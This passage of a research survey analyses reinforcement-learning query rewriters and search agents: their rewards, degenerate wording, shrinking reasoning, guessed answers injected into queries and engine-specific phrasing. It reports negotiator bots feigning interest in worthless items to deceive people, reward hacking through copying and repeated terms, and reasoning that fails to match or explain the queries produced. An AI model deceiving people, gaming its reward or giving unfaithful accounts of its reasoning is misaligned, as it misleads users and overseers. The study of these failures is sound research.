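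When reinforcement learning updated both programs, their language drifted away from English. The Independent quoted one of them writing "balls have zero to me to me to me" and continuing in the same way. The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* quotes Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explaining that "there was no reward to sticking to English language".

To fix this, Lewis and colleagues froze one program in the version that imitated people and trained only the other, without adding a fluency reward. After every four reinforcement learning updates, they made one update on human dialogues. The language then changed only slightly. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts what people write, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on the test dialogues. Lewis and colleagues note that even this rise may reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse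 English. Against the frozen version, the trained program averaged 7.1 points to its opponent's 4.2.

ActiveQA was also trained against a fixed system, and its language still broke down, so freezing the partner isn't enough to prevent this. It probably mattered that the frozen negotiator had learned from ordinary English, while BiDAF had learned from stripped clues. It probably also mattered that the negotiator being trained kept getting updates on human dialogues, which ActiveQA's reinforcement learning stage lacked.

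The negotiators' messages were in fluent English, but some misrepresented the program's goals. Some versions feigned interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a concession. They also began messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed the people they bargained with.

### A reward for resembling another person's query

By 2020, a rewriter had a reward that did refer to human wording. For *Deep Reinforced Query Reformulation for Information Retrieval*, Wang, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) collected 188,292 pairs of queries that shared a relevant document, and treated the two queries in each pair as paraphrases. The rewriter received one query and earned a reward for resembling the other:

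reward = λ · F1 + (1 − λ) · predicted performance

F1 here measures the word overlap between the rewrite and the second query. The other part uses statistics about the rewrite's words to predict how well it will work, because running a search at every step would have made training much slower. In the main version, the prediction favoured words that were frequent in the collection, but not too frequent. λ was 0.5 by default. The reward also counted a repeated word as an error, which should have ruled out "state state state".

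The rewrites had few repeats but were no more readable. "rsa definition key" became "what is the rsa of before", and "how to find the midsegment of a trapezoid" became "what is the trapezoid of before a". Of the 43 rewritten test queries, 35 began with "what is".

The weakness comes from measuring resemblance with F1, which counts shared words and ignores their order. Suppose the paired query is "what is the rsa algorithm". The rewrite "what is the rsa of before" shares four of its six words with that query, so precision is 0.67, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.73. The clearer "rsa algorithm explained" shares only two words and gets 0.5. When many of the paired queries are questions, a string of common question words is likely to score well even if it makes no sense.

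The broken rewrites did little harm to the search results, because Wang and colleagues added them to the original query instead of replacing it. Their search program also ignored stop words, so "what is the rsa of before" contributed little more than a second "rsa". In the final comparison, the rewrites raised NDCG@10 from 0.5462 to 0.5470 with the basic ranking method, and none of their gains was statistically significant.

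The reward doesn't fully explain the poor language either. Wang and colleagues trained other models on the same pairs by imitation alone, and one wrote "how much is the of it to for a concrete floor". Their reward-trained model started without any pre-trained knowledge of words, and they suspect this is why it fell back on "what is" so often.

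## What happens to a language model's queries and reasoning when recall is the reward?

DeepRetrieval started from a more capable model than the early rewriters did. Jiang and colleagues built it from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model that already wrote fluent English. They rewarded it for finding medical papers and tracked the lengths of its queries and reasoning during training.

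### How DeepRetrieval was trained

The main experiment used PubMed, a search engine for medical literature. Each of the 12,801 training topics came from a systematic review, an article that collects the studies on one medical question. The papers the review cited counted as relevant. Each topic listed the patients, the treatment, what the treatment was compared with and the outcome of interest.

The prompt asked for a "think" block and then a query with AND, OR and brackets, so the Boolean form of the queries came from the prompt and not from the reward, which was the sum of a format reward and a retrieval reward. The retrieval reward rose in steps:

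| Recall@3,000 | Retrieval reward |
|---|---|
| 0.7 or more | 5.0 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Below 0.05 | −3.5 |

A query that found 70% of the relevant papers earned as much as one that found them all.

Jiang and colleagues trained the model using PPO with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.001. The smallest gap between reward levels in the table is 0.4. At the theoretical end point of training, a gap of that size multiplies the higher-reward query's probability, relative to the lower-reward query's, by e^(0.4/0.001) = e⁴⁰⁰, or more than 10¹⁷⁰. The penalty could therefore preserve clear wording only among queries that earn the same reward.

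These are the average results on test topics, in percent:

| Source of the query | PubMed | ClinicalTrials.gov |
|---|---|---|
| User's text, unchanged | 10.36 | 18.01 |
| Untrained Qwen, with reasoning | 6.59 | 6.09 |
| Untrained Qwen, without reasoning | 9.46 | 7.97 |
| LEADS, an earlier supervised system | 24.68 | 32.11 |
| DeepRetrieval, with reasoning | 65.07 | 63.18 |
| DeepRetrieval, without reasoning | 51.90 | 53.31 |

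Even without a think block, DeepRetrieval found more than twice as many of the relevant papers on PubMed as LEADS, a larger model trained on queries that GPT-4o wrote and people checked. Reasoning made the untrained model's queries slightly worse, so any benefit from the think block came through training.

### What the learned queries look like

Jiang and colleagues print examples from several search tasks, each with its own prompt and reward:

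| Retriever | User's text | DeepRetrieval's query |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Desmopressin around the time of surgery, to reduce blood transfusions (shortened here) | ((DDAVP) AND (Perioperative Procedures OR Blood Transfusion OR Desmopressin OR Anticoagulant)) AND (Randomized Controlled Trial) |
| BM25 | What is another term for the pivot mounting? | (The alternative term for the pivot mounting, which is the pivot mounting) |
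| BM25 | Ron Dennis is unemployed. | ((Ron Dennis IS-A person AND Ron Dennis IS-A employed) OR ... (then the same again with "unemployed") |
| BGE, a dense retriever | Who is older, Annie Morton or Terry Richardson? | (unchanged) |

A medical librarian could read the PubMed query, but might well think, reasonably, that surgery and transfusion were part of the search. DDAVP is another name for desmopressin. If PubMed treats the two names as equivalent, every paper that matches "DDAVP" also matches the second group, because "Desmopressin" is one of the alternatives in it. The group then has no effect, and the query finds trials of desmopressin for any purpose, including bed-wetting.

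Nothing in the user's text corresponds to the term "Randomized Controlled Trial". The term probably helps because systematic reviews of treatments cite many such trials, and because a narrower search returns fewer irrelevant papers in the first 3,000 results.

Claude-3.5-Sonnet, which had no such training, wrote "(perioperative OR surgery) AND (desmopressin OR DDAVP) AND (blood transfusion)". The Boolean logic is much better, with synonyms grouped together, and the query found 20 of the 27 relevant papers. But Claude's average recall on PubMed was only about 20%, so good Boolean logic is not enough to do well on this test.

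The Ron Dennis query comes from FEVER, a set of factual claims. Its Boolean logic is useless because it covers people both with and without a job, and it has an extra closing bracket. But BM25 treats the query as a list of words, and the name appears four times while "unemployed" appears once. The name therefore counts for more, and the page about Ron Dennis came first, whereas the original claim had returned pages about unemployment. GPT-4o joined the name with AND to nine expressions for being out of work, and got pages on subjects such as job guarantees. The search program evidently didn't enforce the AND, in which case the synonyms outweighed the name.

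GPT-4o also wrote many synonyms for the pivot question, including "swivel mounting" and "rotary mount". DeepRetrieval's version is closer to a normal sentence but is circular, and it mainly makes BM25 count "pivot mounting" twice. The dense query was unchanged, which the prompt explicitly allowed. BGE was trained on questions from the same collection, so an ordinary question suited it.

Readers can take only the query that the model left unchanged at face value. The others look like logical expressions or sentences, but they work for different reasons from the ones their form suggests. However, Jiang and colleagues chose these examples and didn't count how many of the learned queries have such problems.

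### Why the reasoning became shorter

On PubMed, DeepRetrieval's reasoning began to get shorter around step 50 of training, and its length eventually levelled off. For some topics the model skipped reasoning altogether. Jiang and colleagues contrast this with DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning grew longer as it was trained by reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics.

Their explanation is that the reasoning helped the model explore. Training can learn only from queries the model tries, and a model that writes the query straight away may write nearly the same one every time. If it writes a thought first, a remark about another drug name or the type of study can lead it to a query it wouldn't otherwise have written. When that query earns a high reward, training makes its pattern more likely. After enough repetitions, the model can produce the pattern without the remark, so it no longer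 needs the reasoning.

This is a good explanation of why long thoughts stopped being useful, but useless thoughts could have remained if they didn't lower the reward. Jiang and colleagues add that the critic, the network PPO uses to predict the reward, came to assign lower values to words in the think block. That doesn't fully explain the change either. PPO compares the actual reward with the prediction, so a low prediction doesn't by itself make a word less likely.

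The length limit may have contributed, because the thought and query together could be at most 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). Retraining the model with a higher limit would test this, but Jiang and colleagues don't report doing so.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a version without a think block, and its queries grew longer. At step 400 it was earning rewards with long, wordy queries. By step 600 it was repeating terms, with "ovarian atrophy" appearing many times in one query. The long outputs made training and testing more than eight times slower. A test at step 1,000 took about 10.5 hours, compared with one hour for the versions that reasoned, so they stopped the run early.

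The version without reasoning had less training because its run stopped early, which may explain some of the difference between 65.07 and 51.90. It can't explain all of it, because that version had lower recall throughout the run.

The repetition is also harder to explain than in a BM25 query, because in Boolean matching "ovarian atrophy OR ovarian atrophy" finds exactly the same papers as "ovarian atrophy". Jiang and colleagues think the early rewards for long queries got the model into the habit of expanding them endlessly. This is plausible, because training reinforces all the words in a successful query, including the useless ones. If so, the repeated "ovarian atrophy" serves no purpose.

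Long queries weren't necessary for high recall. When Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with a think block and the same settings, it reached about the same recall as Qwen but wrote much shorter queries. Query length seems to have depended on the starting model.

### Reasoning that helps the search but doesn't explain it

If the exploration account is right, a thought only has to lead to a useful query that the model would otherwise have missed. The text before a trained model's query would then mostly leave out the reasons for it. For example, the model presumably learned to add "Randomized Controlled Trial" because it raised the reward on many earlier topics. When the model later writes a query about desmopressin, its thought may mention adding a filter for trials, but it can write the query without explaining where the habit came from, and it may not be able to explain that anyway.

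Researchers sometimes treat success in retrieval as evidence of good reasoning. *Integrating Chain-of-Thought into Generative Retrieval* (2026) describes a model that alternates between writing thoughts and naming documents, with retrieval accuracy as a "proxy reward for thought quality". This proxy is reasonable if a good thought is one that helps to find documents, but it doesn't measure whether the thought is true or whether a person could learn from it why the model chose those documents.

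DeepRetrieval's shortened thoughts could still be clear and accurate, because Jiang and colleagues measured only their length, not their readability or their connection with the queries. Their printed examples of text searches contain only queries, but they print a thought from another task, in which the model writes SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The user wanted the titles of books that are not "Poet", and the trained model planned to "filter out the books where the Type column does not match the value 'Poet'".

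Taken literally, DeepRetrieval's explanation would remove every book except those of type "Poet", which is the opposite of what the user wanted. Its SQL query was correct and kept the books of every other type. The model may have used "filter out" loosely to mean "pick out", and most readers would see what it was trying to do. GPT-4o's thought was clearer and matched its query exactly, but the thought and the query both used the wrong column, so the result was wrong. A reward for correct results would be higher for DeepRetrieval's output, and the slip in its explanation would not lower that reward.

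It is also unclear how much the trained model still relies on its thoughts. The version without a think block learned without one from the start, so its lower recall reflects the value of reasoning over the whole of training. To measure the value of the short thoughts that remain at the end, a researcher would have to blank out or replace them in the trained model and see whether recall falls.

### Guessed answers in the queries

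For questions with short answers, DeepRetrieval used BM25 as its retriever. The reward was 5.0 if any of the first five documents retrieved contained an accepted answer, and it fell in steps to −3.5 if none of the first 3,000 did.

This reward encourages the model to guess the answer and put it in the query. Suppose the question is who is currently the longest-serving Supreme Court justice, and the test data accept only "Anthony Kennedy". If the model remembers that name and includes it in the query, BM25 raises the scores of documents that contain it, which are the documents that earn the reward. A wrong guess raises the scores of documents about someone else. Knowledge injection should therefore help where the model's memory is good. But the reward doesn't account for Kennedy's retirement in 2018, so a user who asked the same question today would get documents chosen to match an outdated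 guess.

To find injected answers, Jiang and colleagues gave Claude-3.5-Sonnet the user's question, the rewritten query and the list of accepted answers. Claude judged whether the query contained an accepted answer, or a paraphrase of one, and whether the model could have derived it from the question alone. If the answer could only have come from prior knowledge, Claude deleted only that part of the query. The researchers then ran the original and edited queries and compared the results.

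In the example given to Claude, the question is how many people lived in New York City in 2020, and the rewritten query is ("population" OR "residents") AND "new york city" AND "2020" AND "8 million". The cleaned version drops "8 million" and keeps everything else.

The results differed widely between three sets of questions. Natural Questions (NQ) contains questions people typed into Google, TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and SQuAD contains questions people wrote about passages they had in front of them. The last three columns give the percentage of questions for which the first document contained the answer.

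| Questions | Queries with an injected answer | User's question | Trained without reasoning | Trained with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 22.1% | 21.9 | 26.9 | 35.5 |
| TriviaQA | 41.5% | 48.2 | 52.0 | 58.4 |
| SQuAD | 4.6% | 36.5 | 37.8 | 38.5 |

After the injected answers were deleted, DeepRetrieval still did well on NQ, so much of its gain there came from better wording. On TriviaQA performance dropped considerably, so the gain depended mainly on the injected answers. On SQuAD the deletions made little difference.

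The exact rates are uncertain because an appendix to the same paper gives 33.4%, 56.9% and 10.5% for the three sets, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The order of the sets is the same in both versions, which supports their conclusion that DeepRetrieval injects answers more often where this helps. They can't attribute answer injection itself to the reward, because GPT-4o and Claude-3.5-Sonnet also injected answers, and fairly often on SQuAD, where it hardly helped.

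Both sets of figures probably understate how often the model guesses, because the method counts a guess only if it matches an accepted answer. If DeepRetrieval had put another justice's name in the query about the Supreme Court, Claude would not have counted the query. The method also misses remembered facts that lead towards the answer but aren't the answer.

Nobody seems to have measured whether the think block identifies the answer in a query as a guess. When Claude checked the queries, it saw only the question, the query and the accepted answers, not the reasoning. A fairly simple test would be to take the queries with injected answers and sort the thoughts before them by whether the answer is described as a guess, presented as a fact or not mentioned. The difference matters to a user because a document found by searching for "Anthony Kennedy" is weaker support for that answer than one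 found by a neutral search.

The table contains one indirect clue. Reasoning added 8.6 points on NQ and 6.4 on TriviaQA, where injection was common, but only 0.7 on SQuAD, where it was rare. Perhaps the model used the think block to recall possible answers, in which case the guess would at least be visible there. Reasoning also helped GPT-4o on the first two sets and not on SQuAD, but it made Claude-3.5-Sonnet's first result slightly worse on all three. These comparisons are too few to replace the test, but they are a reason to run it.

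### Does the shortening recur?

Other rewriters with a think block and a retrieval reward give a mixed picture, and few papers report the length of the reasoning over time. The closest comparison with DeepRetrieval contradicts it on whether reasoning helps at all. Wang, Scells and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBool*, trained Qwen3-4B to write Boolean queries for systematic reviews, again on PubMed. They gave extra reward for correct format and for valid queries, and scored retrieval by both recall r and precision p, the share of the returned papers that are relevant:

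retrieval reward = M · r + M · r^α · log₁₀₁(1 + 100p)

M is a scaling factor. Because r^α multiplies the precision term, precision counts for little until recall is fairly high, and a larger α strengthens this effect. Wang and colleagues compared four prompts. These are their results for α = 1 on 1,000 reviews published after the model's probable knowledge cutoff:

| Prompt | Recall before training | Recall after training | Precision after training |
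|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.010 | 0.704 | 0.030 |
| Free reasoning | 0.068 | 0.545 | 0.050 |
| Reasoning by patients, treatment and outcome | 0.346 | 0.526 | 0.037 |
| Reasoning from an imagined abstract | 0.068 | 0.654 | 0.029 |

Before training, every kind of reasoning helped, partly because the model rarely wrote a valid query without it. After training, the prompt without reasoning gave the highest recall at all three values of α. Queries written after free reasoning found fewer relevant papers but returned fewer irrelevant ones. At α = 1, free reasoning scored higher on F3, which combines precision and recall but gives most of the weight to recall, by 0.135 to 0.120. The lower recall with free reasoning was therefore partly due to narrower searches, not just worse ones.

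The different rewards may explain why the two projects' results differ. DeepRetrieval's reward did nothing to stop queries from growing, and they grew when the model had no think block. Wang and colleagues rewarded precision and rejected any query that matched 200,000 papers or more, so expanding a query endlessly would have earned less reward. The two projects also used different base models, training algorithms and length limits, and no experiment has varied these one at a time. Even so, a language model doesn't always need written reasoning to discover good Boolean queries.

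In conversational search, the reasoning seems to have kept more of its content. In *ConvSearch-R1*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models to rewrite follow-up questions, such as "when did she write it?", so that they make sense alone. They first trained each model to imitate its own best outputs, including the reasoning, and then trained it with a reward based on the rank of the right passage.

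Zhu and colleagues describe one case in which the user asked two questions. Early in training, the model dropped one question in its reasoning, its rewrite covered only the other, and the right passage was not in the first 100 results. Later in training, its reasoning returned to both questions several times, its rewrite covered both, and the right passage ranked first. They mention longer outputs as a drawback of the method, but they are comparing it with rewriters that don't reason, not with an earlier stage of training.

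One would expect this if the reward preserves reasoning that the query depends on. To replace "she" and "it", the model has to work out what they refer to, but it can add a stock pattern, such as a filter for trials, without such reasoning. However, this is a single case, chosen to show why the method succeeds. The later rewrite also contained "pseudo-passages", invented text in the style of a document that might answer the question. These resemble knowledge injection on a larger scale, and the case study doesn't show whether the reasoning identified them as invented.

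Shortening also occurs outside query rewriting. *Thinking Forward and Backward* (2025) followed Search-R1 and two related search agents during training. When the starting model had already learned to follow instructions, the responses of all three agents first grew and then shrank. The paper suggests that the agents learned to leave out redundant steps. But the responses include queries as well as reasoning, so they could also have shrunk because the queries became shorter or fewer.

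The most extreme case of shrinking reasoning involves no searching. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model reads several proposed solutions to a problem and writes a final answer. During reinforcement learning its reasoning quickly shrank, often to just the placeholder from the prompt, "reasoning process here". A version trained to answer without reasoning did only slightly worse. The paper attributes this to the proposed solutions already containing most of the necessary reasoning. A format reward wouldn't penalize the empty reasoning, because the output still contains the required markers.

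## How closely does the learned phrasing fit one search engine?

A rewriter whose score rises during training may have learned to express what users need, or only to use wording that one search engine responds to. *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares rewriters trained for four retrievers, with the same algorithm and the same kind of reward, to see how much the engine matters.

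### Four retrievers

One of the four retrievers was BM25, and the other three were dense retrievers. Qwen3-Embedding and the smaller all-MiniLM-L6-v2 were trained on large labelled sets of matching texts. Contriever was trained to match pairs of passages from the same Wikipedia article, so its training data contained no questions.

The rewriters earned the NDCG@10 of their queries and learned through GRPO. The questions came from RAGBench, a collection of more than 100,000 examples from fields such as finance, law and medicine. Yuan and colleagues wrote three kinds of prompt:

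- The general prompt describes five ways to rewrite a question and doesn't name the retriever.
- The exploratory prompt names the retriever, says something about how it works and asks the model to find a good strategy.
- The specific prompt prescribes one strategy. For Contriever, the model has to invent a document like the one it is looking for. For BM25, it has to write keywords in their most standard form.

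These are the average NDCG@10 scores, out of 100:

| Retriever | User's question | General prompt | Exploratory prompt | Specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 45.5 | 54.5 | 53.2 | 56.3 |
| BM25 | 45.0 | 53.1 | 56.9 | 56.2 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 52.9 | 55.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 61.5 | 64.1 | – | – |

The exploratory prompt gave the highest score of the three with BM25 but the lowest with Contriever, because with Contriever the model settled on keywords early and stopped improving around step 200. Yuan and colleagues say the model worked out for itself that BM25 favours keywords, since its training data must have contained many discussions of BM25. But their exploratory prompt for BM25 gives "keyword-based" as an example strategy, so the model had a strong hint.

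The learned queries look very different for BM25 and Contriever. For BM25, a question about who Dwyane Wade plays for "right now" became a few keywords beginning "Dwyane Wade current". For Contriever, "Who wrote God's Plan?" became an encyclopedia-style paragraph that says Drake wrote and produced the song, then describes the album, the piano loop and the song's chart success. The model's reasoning includes a good explanation for this form, which is that Contriever matches documents with documents, so the query should look like a document. But the paragraph presents an answer from the model's memory as fact, and a reader couldn't tell from it whether the user had asked about the song's writer, sound or chart success.

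The largest model, with 14 billion parameters, learned to write queries like headings, a style nobody had suggested. For the question "Is it possible to be white and latino?", the rewrite "Can someone be both white and Latino?" had an NDCG@10 of 0.542, while "Being white and Latino" reached 0.965, although the two mean almost the same thing. Contriever's training on article passages may explain why the heading scored higher, but this is one example and Yuan and colleagues didn't test the explanation.

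The reasoning before this query is also misleading. It ends with the proposed query "Can a person be both white and Latino?", labeled a statement, but the model then wrote "Being white and Latino". Someone who read only the reasoning would expect a query very close to the one that scored 0.542.

What the rewriter learned for Contriever carried over to 14 document collections it hadn't trained on, where it raised the average score from 28.84 to 34.98. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no such training, lowered the average to 27.40 even with a prompt written for Contriever, so prompting for the recommended style was not enough. One clear exception was Quora, where the trained rewriter lowered the score from 83.36 to 77.27. The documents in that collection are questions, so turning questions into passages probably hurts retrieval there.

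### Do the queries work on another engine?

Yuan and colleagues conclude that a strategy learned for one retriever doesn't transfer reliably to another. However, they didn't run one rewriter's queries on another rewriter's engine. They measured how far apart the successful queries for two engines were:

distance² = ‖average features of the queries for engine A − average features of the queries for engine B‖²

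Yuan and colleagues calculated the distance between the rewriters' queries twice, once with features that represent meaning and once with word counts weighted by rarity. After multiplication by 100, the distance in meaning was typically below 2, while the distance in wording was often above 20, especially between rewriters trained with BM25 and those trained with dense retrievers. They take this to mean that the rewriters look for the same information in different styles.

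That fits the examples, but the two distances use different scales, so 20 on one isn't ten times as much as 2 on the other. Word counts also reflect both style and content, so the paragraph about Drake differs from a keyword query partly because it contains extra facts.

*Annotation-Free Reinforcement Learning Query Rewriting via Verifiable Search Reward* reports a more direct test. *Annotation-Free Reinforcement Learning Query Rewriting via Verifiable Search Reward* (2025) trained separate rewriters for a keyword engine, a dense text engine, a hybrid of the two and a multi-modal engine, which handles more than plain text. These are the NDCG@3 scores when the multi-modal engine ran the queries:

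| Source of the query | NDCG@3 |
|---|---|
| User's question | 73.84 |
| Untrained rewriter | 73.53 |
| Trained for the keyword engine | 41.30 |
| Trained for the dense text engine | 42.29 |
| Trained for the hybrid engine | 77.60 |
| Trained for this engine | 82.10 |

Two of the rewriters did far worse than the original question. The one trained for the hybrid engine still helped, perhaps because it was trained on two scoring methods at once and could rely less on the peculiarities of either. But the text and multi-modal engines seem to have searched different collections, so some of the loss may come from the change of documents.

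The reverse test is harder to interpret. On the keyword engine, the user's questions scored 72.90, the untrained model scored 20.01, and the rewriter trained for the multi-modal engine scored 21.44. Most of the drop in score therefore came from how the model already rewrote queries before training, not from what it learned about the other engine.

By contrast, the more recent *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search* (2026) concludes that its rewriting isn't tied to the retriever. It trained a rewriter with BM25, then switched to two dense retrievers without retraining it. On TopiOCQA, a set of conversational questions, both gave better results than BM25 on every measure. But a better retriever can improve the results of almost any sensible query, so a stricter test would compare this rewriter with one trained for the dense retriever. The task also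 makes transfer easier, because rewriting a follow-up question mostly means replacing pronouns with names, which any engine needs.

The style of a query seems to depend more on the engine. *When should I search more* (2026) trained one set of rewriters with BM25 and another with ANCE, a dense retriever. The rewriters trained with BM25 tended to write a single list of keywords, while those trained with ANCE tended to write several queries that resembled questions or statements.

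### Training for keywords on purpose

Some developers want keywords from the start. QUESTER, which wrote the "veggie chicken" query, is an example. Satouf and colleagues argue that its reward should reflect both the quality of the results and the speed of the search, but they left speed out because it made no difference in their first experiments. They used a soft version of NDCG, which depends on the scores behind the ranking as well as the ranking itself. If documents i and j have BM25 scores sᵢ and sⱼ, the reward treats the order as uncertain:

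P(i ranks above j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)/ν))

With this reward, two queries that produce the same ranking can receive different rewards. Suppose a relevant document scores 0.5 points higher than an irrelevant one. With ν at 0.5, as in the main version of QUESTER, P is 0.73. If the model writes every word twice and BM25 counts repeated words linearly, all scores double, the gap grows to 1 point and P rises to 0.88, although the ranking hasn't changed. So unless the training program rescales the scores, repeating a whole query can increase the reward whenever the relevant documents already score higher.

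Satouf and colleagues don't discuss this effect, but it might help explain why "chicken" occurs 12 times. A simple test would be to compare the repetition in this version with that in a version trained on ordinary NDCG. They trained such a version, and its average was only 0.4 points lower, so the soft reward isn't necessary for finding good keywords. Training itself mattered much more, since the untrained model, given the same prompt, scored about 6 points lower than users' original queries. QUESTER's searches took about 28 milliseconds, compared with 16 for the original queries, not counting the time the model needed to write the keywords.

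A later system puts a cost on common words and long queries. Satouf, D'Erasmo and colleagues (2026), in *STORM*, used this reward:

R = NDCG − λ_DF · Σ DF(w) + λ_L · log p(query)

The NDCG term rewards words that move relevant documents up the ranking, whether or not they come from the question. In the second term, DF(w) is the share of all documents that contain the word w. With λ_DF at 0.005, a word found in 90% of documents incurs a penalty of 0.0045, while one found in 1 in 1,000 incurs almost none. The penalty discourages function words and vague nouns but hardly discourages repeating a rare word. It also keeps searches fast, because common words give BM25 more documents to process.

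The last term uses the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the query. This logarithm is negative, so every token lowers the reward, and an unexpected token lowers it more. With λ_L at 0.01, a token with a probability of 0.5 lowers the reward by about 0.007, and one with a probability of 0.01 lowers it by about 0.046. The term therefore favours short queries made of predictable words. During training, STORM also scores unfinished queries and drops the weak ones. BM25 can't score half a word, so this term guides the model at the start of a word.

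This last term uses the model's current probabilities, so it rewards phrasing the model already tends to produce, whether or not that is ordinary English. A KL penalty instead compares the model with its starting version. Once the model regularly writes keyword lists, they become probable and score well on this term. The published trials changed the weights of the two added terms only together, so the separate effect of each on the wording is predicted from the formula and has not been tested.

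At 8 billion parameters, STORM averaged an NDCG@10 of 47.5 on 12 collections outside its training data, compared with 40.1 for the original queries and 44.4 for QUESTER at the same size. It also raised the average over 18 languages from 38.5 to 48.4, although it was trained only on English. Satouf and colleagues suggest that STORM learned a general preference for words that carry content. These results show transfer to new documents and languages, but all the tests used BM25, so they don't show whether the gains would transfer to another engine.

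For the question "what type of tissue are bronchioles", STORM raised NDCG@10 from 44.1 to 92.7. After the search program stripped the word endings, the most frequent terms in STORM's query were "bronchiol" (13 times), "tissu" (10) and "type" (6), followed by terms such as "epithelium", "columnar", "ciliat", "connect" and "smooth". STORM joins three rewrites into one query, so some of the repetition comes from joining them rather than from what the model learned.

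This list still gives the most weight to the subject of the question, and its rarer terms look like possible answers, since epithelium and connective tissue are types of tissue. But it doesn't show which answer the model treated as likely, or why 13 repetitions are better than 8. There is also no reasoning text to check, because both QUESTER and STORM ran with the model's thinking mode off.

Anyone who knows BM25 can read the repeated words as weights. W2P, an older method without reward training, also repeats words, using a formula to set the number of repeats by each word's importance. For the same question, it included "tissu" 231 times and "bronchiol" 207 times. Satouf and colleagues say users can analyse QUESTER's queries, which matters in fields such as law and medicine. That seems right for specialists, but neither paper reports a test with users.

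### When copying the question pays

A rewriter may have little to improve when the retriever is already strong. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (2026) tested rewrites by GPT-4.1, which had no retrieval training. The rewrites helped BM25 most but helped little with SPLADE++, a neural keyword engine, where the original query was often best. In *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025), every rewriting method lowered the scores of the best retriever. The effect of rewriting also depends on the collection. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026) found that rewriting made dense retrieval 6 to 11% worse on financial questions but mostly improved it on questions about COVID-19.

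In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reproduced earlier retrieval-reward methods, including DeepRetrieval's, with the dense retriever BGE, and the models tended to copy the user's question. As on FEVER, BGE already did well with the original questions, and even sensible rewrites often lowered the score.

Wang and colleagues call this copying reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the designers intended. The label is debatable, because the original questions scored higher (0.6633) than the untrained model's rewrites (0.6366) on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, and no other query could state the user's question more exactly. The main problem was that a model that always copies never discovers the rewrites that would do better.

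To prevent copying, they subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the query was identical to the question. They also replaced a prompt that told the model to keep good questions unchanged with one that encouraged it to explore. These are their results on HotpotQA:

| Training condition | NDCG@10 | Share of questions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt allows copying | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt encourages exploration | 0.694 | 95.1% |
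| The same, with a penalty of 0.02 | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The new prompt accounts for nearly all of the change. The penalty removed most of the remaining copies but lowered the score slightly, as one would expect if some questions could not be improved. It also applies only to exact copies, so a trivial edit avoids it.

### Does the named strategy match the rewrite?

The SAGE prompt offers five numbered strategies, and the model must give the number of the one it used:

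1. **Semantic expansion** adds related concepts or context.
2. **Entity disambiguation** makes clear which person or thing a name refers to.
3. **Sub-question decomposition** splits a complex question or fills in its missing steps.
4. **Concise rewriting** removes unnecessary words.
5. **Neutralized claim reformulation** turns a claim into a neutral question, so that the search can find evidence on either side.

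Wang and colleagues say this makes the model's intent interpretable. The strategy names are easier to understand than an unexplained change of wording, but the paper reports no check that the strategy number matches the rewrite. Such a check would be difficult because the categories overlap. The prompt's example of strategy 3 changes "Where was the CEO of SpaceX born?" to "Where was Elon Musk, the CEO of SpaceX, born?", which a reader could just as well call strategy 2. Neither name shows that the model supplied "Elon Musk" from memory.

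One version of the reward can even be higher when the model gives the wrong strategy number. It ranks the strategies by average score within a group of rewrites, then divides each rewrite's score by its strategy's rank. Suppose two rewrites labelled 1 score 0.9 and 0.7, and two labelled 4 score 0.6 each. Strategy 1 ranks first and strategy 4 second, so each rewrite labelled 4 earns 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. If the model had labelled one of them 1 without changing the query, strategy 1 would still rank first and that rewrite would earn 0.6. The prompt instructs the model to report the strategy it used, but the reward doesn't enforce this.

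This version raised NDCG@10 on HotpotQA from 0.6633 for the original questions to 0.6955, with an average output of 66 tokens. GPT-4.1 reached 0.7118 without training for the task. Wang and colleagues interpret the shorter outputs as more direct reasoning, but a short explanation with an unchecked label could also describe the rewrite less completely.

### Specialist language or an engine's quirk?

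A keyword query follows a convention that a specialist can learn. Examples include the bronchiole query, the keywords about Dwyane Wade, and most of the "veggie chicken" query. Readers who know how BM25 works can identify the topic and see what the model emphasized, though the exact term counts may reflect the reward or the length limit more than the user's need.

"Being white and Latino" is easier to read and its topic is clear, but it scored higher because it is a phrase instead of a question. That preference is closer to a quirk of Contriever and is unrelated to what the user wanted. ActiveQA's "What is name" is a clearer example, because it opened nearly every query, whatever the question was about.

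The paragraph about Drake is harder to classify. A specialist would recognise the form, because writing an imaginary document is an established technique for dense retrieval, but it makes the question hard to see. An engine-specific form can therefore be conventional and still less informative than a list of keywords.

Wording can also fit the document collection instead of the engine. Yuan and colleagues describe a search about what would happen if the US dollar stopped being the world's reserve currency. After earlier results showed that the collection contained company filings, the model added "corporate financial strategies" to its query. NDCG@10 reached 93.74 out of 100. The query is in clear English, but a reader who didn't know about the filings would think the user had asked about companies.

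## How do search agents rewarded for correct answers word their searches?

Agents rewarded for a correct final answer mostly search in ordinary English, often in the user's own words. The faults researchers have measured are repeating a query, writing one that the program can't run, and not searching at all.

### What Search-R1 writes

In Search-R1, Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. An agent could take at most four actions per question, and the dense retriever E5 returned three Wikipedia passages for each query. The agent was rewarded only if its final answer exactly matched a reference answer. Later studies have reused Search-R1's prompt, training questions and search engine.

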